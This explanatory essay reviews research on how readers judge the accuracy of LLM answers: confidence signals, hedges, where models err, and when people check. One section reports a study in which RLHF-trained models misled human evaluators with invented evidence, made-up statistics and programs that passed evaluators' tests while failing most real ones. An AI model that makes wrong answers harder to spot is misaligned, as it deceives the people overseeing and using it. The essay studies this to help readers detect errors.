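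Listeners help to impose this penalty. *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* examines the idea that speakers commit themselves to what they assert, and that listeners hold them accountable if it proves false. The penalty matters less when a speaker's interests differ from the listener's. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* concludes that trusting confident people may be justified when everyone shares a goal, as on a hiring committee, but that it leaves people vulnerable to those who fake confidence, such as influencers selling sponsored products.

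People also use confidence badly when it is informative. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that participants discounted advisers who were overconfident in general, but much less than they should have. They also gave too little weight to changes in an adviser's confidence from one question to the next, even though these changes were highly predictive of accuracy. Readers need such changes within a single source to find the wrong sentence in an otherwise good answer.

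A witness can consider the consequences of a confident mistake before speaking. For an LLM, the penalty for such a mistake has to come mostly from training, and the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise don't include one.

### What readers infer from an LLM's explanation

An LLM produces a signal of its uncertainty, but readers don't normally see it. The model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. When it answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to "A", for example, can serve as a measure of its confidence in that answer.

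Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with what people infer from the text in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. For the trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

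The researchers chose questions across a wide range of model confidence, which made the sets unusually hard. The models answered 55%, 50% and 63% of the questions correctly, though GPT-4o mini had answered 85% correctly in a larger set of 5,000 trivia questions. The main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Of the participants, 122 saw the models' default explanations.

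Steyvers and colleagues used two measures. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows both measures for the models' own probabilities, for readers of the default text, and for readers of text worded to match the model's confidence.

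| Model | AUC, model | AUC, default text | AUC, matched wording | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, default text | Calibration error, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Readers of the default text could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.59), though the models' probabilities separated them fairly well (AUC 0.75). Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. If confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves with equal spread, d′ is about 0.3 for the readers and about 1 for the models. The readers' d′ isn't much better than the 0.2 or so for people judging whether strangers are lying, although the tasks are very different.

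The calibration gap is the corresponding difference in calibration error. It was large for the multiple-choice questions, mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. It was small for GPT-4o mini. Readers of its explanations had a roughly correct idea of how often it was right, but they were no better at picking out the wrong answers.

These results have two limitations. The prompt included the model's earlier answer and a request to explain it, but no question about how sure the model was, so one-sided explanations are hardly surprising. Participants also read no explanations written by people. They might have found it just as hard to tell when a person was defending a guess at a physics question.

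### Length and polish

In a further experiment with 179 new participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations by GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The shortest stated only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

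People make the same mistake with human writing. Steyvers and colleagues cite 2023 work by Goldberg and colleagues in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the extra text added no new information. But readers can probably infer more from length when the author is human, because writing several coherent paragraphs about a subject takes a person effort and usually some knowledge of it. An LLM can easily produce them about almost anything.

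In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge anonymized answers from several LLMs over three rounds of tasks from different disciplines. The evaluators often confused qualities they were meant to rate separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let wrong answers pass if these were well formed. Fluent language, a coherent structure and plausible-looking citations helped hide errors.

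The study is mostly useful as a description of how this happens. Each round changed both the tasks and the instrument for rating answers, so it's hard to say whether evaluators did worse because the material was denser, the instrument had changed, or they were tired.

### Hedged wording

If readers take tone as a sign of accuracy, an obvious remedy is to match the tone to the model's confidence. The experiment on length also tested whether readers respond to hedges. Each explanation began by stating that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the probability the model gave its answer. Readers' confidence rose with each step.

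Steyvers and colleagues then simulated wording that matched the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when the model's probability was up to 65%, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%. In these ratings, the discrimination gap was about 65% smaller for GPT-3.5, 51% smaller for GPT-4o mini and 35% smaller for PaLM 2. The calibration gap was about 71% smaller for GPT-3.5 and 48% smaller for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, readers' calibration error was lower than the model's.

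These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. No participant read a full set of matched explanations, and the researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65, lower than 0.69 but still better than the 0.59 for default text.

However, matched wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped them notice that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. In ordinary use, they could have looked up the answer.

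Other experiments also show that people respond strongly to hedges. In a simulated trivia task, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured how the phrase introducing an answer affected how often people relied on it (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024).

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
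| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The task also didn't use real LLM answers. But it seems clear that a few words at the start of an answer can determine whether people use it.

Kim, Liao and colleagues ran a larger experiment with medical questions in 2024 ("I'm Not Sure, But..."). First-person hedges made participants less likely to agree with answers from a fictional LLM-based search engine. The participants' own answers also became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

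An LLM's hedges help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if the LLM hedges more often when it is wrong, which depends on how well its confidence signal tracks accuracy.

### How well an LLM's confidence tracks accuracy

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published AUC figures for how well models' confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. For realistic factual questions, the figures mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 across various models and methods. Steyvers and colleagues report figures in the same range for older models. A reader who could see a model's confidence perfectly, but knew nothing else about the subject, would therefore miss many errors or reject many correct answers.

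The same paper gives the example of a model that is well calibrated but wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 would be correct. If the model kept 375 of those, it could keep only about 20 of the 250 wrong ones, so it would have to withhold about 600 answers in total. Few people would want to use such a model. Most frontier models in the paper's comparison seldom decline to answer, and they get more wrong as a result.

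How confident an LLM sounds can also vary regardless of whether its answer is correct. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) built a dataset by giving an LLM a question with its correct answer and asking for 50 replies, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to complete uncertainty. The model therefore had to express doubt about an answer that was in the prompt. Ordinary users can change the tone too, perhaps without meaning to. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns that prompts giving a model an "Expert" role can make it overconfident, which may lead people to trust wrong answers.

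### Training on human approval

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two explanations for why LLMs sound surer than the probabilities they assign to their answers warrant. One is that after writing an answer, a model continues with text that fits it, much as people grow fonder of an option after choosing it. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, and developers build a reward model that predicts the ratings and train the LLM to score highly on it. The LLM's score rises when its answers improve, but also when its wrong answers become harder to spot.

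Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the second effect happens in practice. In one task, an LLM answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model using people's judgments of arguments on the same task, and another using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

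Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings for programming, so they designed a substitute. In a pilot study, reviewers had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts (0.59) about as well as reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

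They then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the arguments. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and they could run the programs on their own tests.

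| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments on the same task | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Wen and colleagues call the share of wrong outputs that people accept the "false positive rate". It is one minus the detection rate, so for the first row the detection rate fell from 59% to 35%. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Since acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 18 to 24 points, acceptance of correct outputs probably rose less or even fell. That suggests a loss of sensitivity and not just more lenient evaluators. (The comparison isn't exact, because the figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that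 the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.)

The evaluators' comments help to explain the change. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one option and ended up supporting the other, a contradiction that was easy to spot. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. Wrong programs written after RLHF often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas earlier ones had typically failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read. One fooled its evaluator even though it passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version passed 58%, and the evaluator had caught it. These changes removed the visible errors that people catch most easily.

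Evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the later versions (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The time limits are a bigger concern, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, far more than most people can read in three minutes. Evaluators often had to judge an argument about a text they mostly hadn't read. Readers with more time would presumably have caught more errors. The programming reward was also deliberately crude. A model would gain much less from passing only two tests if developers ran hundreds on each program.

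Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem seems to come from rewarding what looks right to a hurried judge. Developers can avoid much of it in areas such as programming, where they can check answers automatically, but they can't easily check legal or personal advice this way.

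Human advisers face a similar pressure. In experiments where advisers tried to sell their advice, *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* found that they were overconfident, that overconfidence helped them sell, and that competition made them more overconfident. But a customer who loses money on bad advice can stop buying it and warn others, while a rater who approves a wrong answer after three minutes may never learn of the mistake. The model's training then treats that answer as a success.

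## Whether people can predict where a source will be wrong

Readers who have time to check only part of a text must guess where the errors are. Suppose that 10 of 100 statements are wrong and a reader can look up 20. Checking 20 at random would find two errors on average, while checking the 20 that seem most suspicious might find six with the same amount of work.

People predict where another person will be wrong from long experience of which abilities go together. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add. A pharmacist who knows about an obscure drug interaction probably knows the usual dose of ibuprofen. People tend to make mistakes near the limits of what they know, so someone who answers a hard question correctly is more likely to get easier ones right, and someone who gets an easy question wrong is more likely to get harder ones wrong. These inferences will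 mislead people reading an LLM's answers if its abilities go together differently.

### Predicting one answer from another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalize from an LLM's performance on one question to another. Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then saw whether it had got a different question right and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, medicine and logic puzzles.

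For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to the first did not change people's expectations about the second. When people did revise their expectations, they seemed to reason much as they would about a person. In a statistical model fitted to their judgments, the average chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The model also predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would affect expectations about advanced chemistry, while a right answer would barely affect them. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

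All of those judgments were about LLMs. Vafa and colleagues compared LLMs with people only in a much smaller study, using 585 pairs of questions about high-school chemistry and logical deduction. Fifteen people and several LLMs had answered the questions. Participants knew that each answer came from a person or an AI system, but not which. People were right more often than LLMs when participants expected a right answer, and wrong more often when participants expected a wrong one. The paper graphs this difference but gives no single figure for its size. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants did "quite well" with people and "much worse" with LLMs, but it does not separate this small comparison from the 19,000 judgments.

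Beliefs about AI can't explain the difference, because the sources were hidden. Overall accuracy can't explain it either, because a more accurate source would have been right more often in both cases. The most likely explanation is the one Rambachan gave MIT, that LLMs don't show "patterns of expertise like people would". The result may not hold more widely, since it comes from two subjects and 15 people.

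Vafa and colleagues also point out that a more capable model can be worse for its users. For example, one LLM might only be able to do arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Users of the first soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic, and get right answers. Users of the second see that it can do multivariable calculus and reasonably assume that it can also do single-variable calculus, which is easier. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers are wrong.

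To test whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match each model's answers:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the probability the person gives to its being right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user with weight α relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. The researchers averaged the score over many pairs of questions and divided the average by the highest possible value.

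| Threshold | Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Vafa and colleagues tested eight models. The most capable, OpenAI's GPT-4, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

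That conclusion seems too strong for a gap of 0.013 on 500 sampled pairs. At the 99% threshold, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. The table therefore implies that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. Making fewer errors also barely raises GPT-4's score at this threshold. And the expectations came from the statistical model, not from people who had watched GPT-4 at work. The numbers do support the weaker claim that GPT-4's greater ability gave people no better idea of where its remaining errors were.

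### Hard questions and easy ones

Readers can also use how hard a question looks to predict whether a model will get it wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested how well this works on 32 models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open project BLOOM. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named the largest city near a given place, answered science questions and reworked information such as timetables. The researchers rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people that participants would expect to fail it.

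The models got worse as questions got harder for people, so readers' sense of difficulty is informative. But almost no questions were so easy that people could rely on the models to get them right. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest items right. GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, but it improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, with little clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe how people who see a model add 50-digit numbers may start using it as a calculator, only for it to fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

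Predicting where a model is likely to be wrong can be useful even if the model also makes errors elsewhere. Suppose a model gets 5% of 80 easy questions wrong and half of 20 hard ones. Someone who checks only the hard questions will find 10 of the 14 errors, far more than they could expect to find by checking 20 questions at random, but will miss four errors they didn't expect.

Human experts often say "I don't know" when a question is beyond their knowledge. The early models in the study often failed to give an answer at all, which was easy to notice. Later models mostly gave plausible wrong answers instead, and non-answers almost disappeared with GPT-4. Non-answers also didn't become reliably more common as questions got harder.

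In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked people, mostly non-experts, to classify models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or to say they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers at nearly every level of difficulty. The only exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. The paper plots acceptance rates for each task and difficulty level but gives no overall figure. Futurism reported that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers, but that range doesn't separate wrong answers they accepted from right ones they rejected.

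Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject answers to those questions more often, possibly because people can't check the answers to questions they find hard. Recognizing that a question is hard can help a reader decide where to look more closely, but the reader still needs enough knowledge to see that an answer is wrong.

### Whether newer models are more predictable

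The newest models Zhou and colleagues tested date from 2023. They left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, both of which are now common. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives no clear sign that errors have become easier to predict.

Human judgments of difficulty still help predict where LLMs will be wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) tested LLMs on predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments and found that they did better on the tasks that human experts considered feasible and less difficult. The models' own confidence ratings did not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

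If a model could predict its own errors, it could warn the reader. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked LLMs to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. Most did better than chance, but all were overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would fail, except within Anthropic's Claude family. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks, when a warning would arguably be most useful.

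Alternatively, readers could learn a list of subjects to avoid. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for such subjects in a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems covering 49 skills. They counted a skill as worth a warning if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a warning about that skill would not cover almost nine tenths of the model's errors.

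This result is partly due to the fixed cut-off, because a more accurate model will have fewer skills with an error rate above one in three. GPT-4o's errors may still cluster at lower rates. Even so, as a model improves, users can avoid fewer of its mistakes by ruling out whole topics, and they need finer distinctions to predict the rest.

People can learn to predict some of a model's errors. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 of them became better at predicting its failures on a set of test questions. The accuracy of their predictions rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions that didn't fit. Participants saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and all were doctoral students in language technology or their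 friends, so other people might gain less.

Even a model's record on the same task can be a poor predictor of whether it will fail next time. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) ran 12 models three times each on an educational assessment task, and several that were flawless on one run failed outright on another. In many of these failures, the model seems not to have finished the task, which users would notice more easily than a false statement.

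### Fabrications and omissions

Readers also need to guess what kind of error to look for. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, compared errors in consent forms for 70 patients at a Beijing hospital about to receive targeted drugs for rheumatic diseases. Each patient's physician had written one form, and an LLM, DeepSeek-V4-pro, wrote another from the patient's case data. Two other physicians checked every clinical statement against the records, and a third settled disagreements.

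| Kind of error | LLM's forms | Physicians' forms | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 19 of 70 (27.1%) | 0 of 70 | below 0.01 |
| Omission | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 14 of 70 (20.0%) | 0.23 |
| Inaccuracy | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) | 0.77 |

The fabrications were mostly plausible medical inferences that the LLM stated as facts about the patient. In a hypothetical example, the LLM writes on a form that a patient tested negative for tuberculosis because doctors usually test for it before such treatment, but the patient's record contains no result. When the LLM omitted something, it was typically an earlier diagnosis or something that made the treatment riskier for that patient.

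The difference in fabrications is too large to attribute to chance, although 0 out of 70 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% among the physicians. But the physicians also said less, with a median score of 1 for their coverage of alternative treatments, against 5 for the LLM, so they had fewer chances to make a false claim. The difference in omissions could easily be due to chance. The study may also understate how much physicians leave out, since it excluded patients whose forms had a core section left empty. It didn't grade how serious each error was.

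A reader can find fabrications on a form by tracing each statement back to the patient's record. This is tedious, but the form lists everything to check. The same procedure can't reveal an omission, because every statement on the form may be true while the patient's history of hepatitis is missing. To find omissions, the reader has to start with the record or a checklist and look for each item on the form. This may be one reason why Panko's spreadsheet checkers found so few omissions when working alone.

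A senior doctor used to looking for gaps in colleagues' forms could therefore check an LLM's draft carefully and still miss its most common error. Xie and colleagues recommend that physicians verify every item in these drafts, and that the drafts state "information not provided" for anything missing from the record.

General reading doesn't seem to be enough to catch fabrications. Three rheumatologists with access to the patients' data scored all the forms without knowing who or what had written them. They gave the LLM's forms a median overall score of 60, against 50 for the physicians'. The median score for fidelity to the record was 4 for both. The LLM's forms did slightly worse on fidelity, but the difference wasn't significant after adjustment, even though more than a quarter of them contained a fabrication. Scoring a form is a different task from looking for errors, so these results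 don't give a detection rate.

### Whether LLM mistakes lack a pattern

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that society's safeguards suit human error and will need additions for AI. For example, casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes if they do one task for too long, and surgical teams count their instruments so that none stays inside the patient. They say human mistakes usually come in clusters at the edges of a person's knowledge, become more frequent when the person is tired, and are accompanied by admissions of ignorance. They claim that LLM mistakes come at seemingly random times and don't cluster by topic, so an LLM might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They also claim that LLMs state their mistakes as confidently as true statements.

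They offer this in a short essay without measurements, and the claim about clustering does not hold in general. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested made more errors on harder questions, and Stringham and colleagues found that errors were concentrated in certain subjects. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered nearly all the questions correctly, and their errors were concentrated in questions that required Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability in light of new evidence) or involved changing scientific knowledge. A genetic counsellor could use this pattern to decide what to check first.

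Different models in the genetics study also gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking an LLM the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combining the answers. That should help with errors that a model makes only sometimes, but not with those it makes every time. The genetics result suggests that a second model may repeat those errors.

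The claim about confidence is better supported, at least for the text that readers see. The default explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested gave readers little sign of which answers were wrong.

The examples of strange errors may mislead readers about what to look for. Readers can reject an absurd claim, such as a cabbage eating a goat, without help. But the fabrications in the consent forms made medical sense, so someone had to check them against the records. A reader who expects LLM errors to look strange could become less suspicious of a false statement because it sounds normal.

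LLMs also make many mistakes that people make, as Schneier and Sanders acknowledge. Rewording a question can change an LLM's answer, just as it can change the results of an opinion poll. Some LLMs guess familiar place names too often, or lose track of facts in the middle of a long document. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 LLMs on everyday reasoning problems. The people got 71% right on average. Both groups tended to struggle with the same categories of problem, and small changes in wording often caused errors in both.

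LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared human and model errors in more detail in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they had an LLM try to edit a program for the correct rule so that it produced that answer. The edited program is a plausible reconstruction of the mistaken rule. This worked for about half of the human errors and a slightly larger share of the errors by two recent reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

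Both people and models settled on rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. Their most common error was to base the rule on the wrong feature, such as recolouring the rightmost shape when the rule was to recolour the least common one. This accounted for about 45% of the human errors that the researchers could reconstruct. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share rose from 43% with little reasoning to 62% with a lot, so its errors became more systematic as it became more accurate. Statistical classifiers could barely distinguish the more accurate models' errors from people's.

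However, people and models often made these errors on different puzzles. Across the 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. Some of the agreement between models is unsurprising, since three of the four were GPT-OSS-120B at different levels of reasoning effort. The puzzles are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

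A correlation of about 0.3 does not help a reader much in deciding what to check. Zhou and colleagues found a much stronger relationship between human difficulty and LLM errors, but their questions ranged from very easy to nearly impossible (the addition problems used numbers of one to 100 digits), and they averaged results over groups of questions. Similarly, a reader's sense of difficulty is probably useful for recognizing that a long calculation needs more checking than a simple sum, but much less useful for choosing between two statements that look about equally hard.

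## Whether people check at all

A reader who misses an error may have checked the statement and found nothing wrong, or may never have checked it. A check is any deliberate test of a statement, such as reworking a sum, looking up a fact or running a program. Leaving aside errors that readers spot at first sight, the detection rate is the share of false statements that readers check multiplied by the share of those checks that reveal the error. A detection rate of 40% could come from readers who check everything and find 40% of the errors, or from readers who check half of the statements and find 80% of the errors among them. The second group could find more errors by checking more statements, but the first already checks everything and would need better checks.

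Peer reviewers, spreadsheet inspectors and the evaluators Wen and colleagues hired had the job of finding faults, so they had probably checked the work in most cases where they missed an error. Someone who asks an LLM to summarize a contract doesn't have that job and can use the summary without checking it.

### When a check is worth making

Checking takes time, so nobody should check everything. A check is worth making when

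probability of error × probability that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an office worker gets a spreadsheet formula from somebody else. Testing it takes three minutes and reveals 80% of errors, while a wrong formula would take an hour to fix later. If the source is wrong 20% of the time, a test saves an average of 0.20 × 0.80 × 60 = 9.6 minutes, well over the three it takes. At an error rate of 2%, it saves only about one minute, so the worker does better to skip it. The time saved equals the time spent testing at an error rate of 3 / (0.80 × 60), or 6.25%.

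| Source is wrong | Check finds | Loss from an uncaught error | Average saving | Worth three minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1 hour | 9.6 minutes | Yes |
| 2% | 80% | 1 hour | 1.0 minute | No |
| 2% | 80% | 10 hours | 9.6 minutes | Yes |
| 20% | 20% | 1 hour | 2.4 minutes | No |

The third row shows why even a very reliable source is worth checking when an error would be serious. The last row shows why people may reasonably not check an unreliable source if they know too little to find its mistakes.

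A more accurate source can also leave more errors uncaught. Over 1,000 formulas, the source that is wrong 20% of the time makes 200 errors. The worker tests every formula, catches 160 errors and misses 40. If the error rate drops to 5%, testing would take more time than it saves, so the worker stops testing and misses all 50 errors. The detection rate falls from 80% to zero, but the worker still saves time, because testing and repairs took 5,400 minutes and repairs alone take 3,000.

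In practice, readers have to guess most of these quantities. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how often an LLM's answers to hard multiple-choice questions are right, and anyone who does so will check too little. The loss may also fall on someone else, such as a patient or client, which gives the reader less reason to check than the rule implies. A single LLM answer can also contain many claims. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking, and concludes that users can't realistically verify every response.

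### Reasoning problems with a chatbot that is secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people a chatbot for problems they could check in their heads. Their three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

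The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, appeared on the same page as the question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants could consult or ignore it before typing their own final answer.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 14 (the abstract gives 15). Both chatbot averages include the nearly half of questions on which participants never opened the chat.

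The paper reports two figures for how often people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. The figure for the first experiment is 79.8%, which The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* rounds to 80%. The figure pooled from all three experiments, including the conditions with time pressure or rewards, is 73.2%. Both count only questions on which the participant opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and got the question right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1% of the time.

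Neither figure measures how often the chatbot changed somebody's mind, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves. Participants without a chatbot were wrong on 54% of the questions. If people who left the chat closed did as well as those participants, people who opened it and saw a wrong answer answered incorrectly about 81% of the time. The chatbot would then have added about 27 points to their error rate. This estimate is rough because people who open the chat may be worse at such problems to begin with.

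In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. In the table, rejecting the chatbot's answer counts as flagging an error, so that d′ can be calculated from Shaw and Nave's percentages. All the figures are for questions on which the participant opened the chat.

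| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 7% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 25% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 28% | 33% | −0.1 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

Under time pressure, participants were no more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, though some may have rejected answers only because they ran out of time. With rewards and feedback, they rejected wrong answers twice as often and right answers slightly less often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

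This is good evidence that many people who accept a wrong answer could have caught it. The problems were no easier in the last condition, so the difference must come from effort or from what the feedback taught participants. The experiment can't separate the two, because everyone who got rewards also got feedback. Rewards mean people lose more by missing an error, while feedback can show them that the chatbot is often wrong, so they expect more errors. Part of the improvement also has little to do with how people treat a chatbot, since rewards and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on a question where no chatbot was available.

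Shaw and Nave call the acceptance of wrong answers "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from participants' answers. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, got the wrong answer of 10 cents and saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered, even though they had checked. So would someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

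Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it. Confidence didn't fall reliably as participants got more wrong answers. People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and accepted more of its wrong answers, while people who did better on a short intelligence test accepted fewer.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

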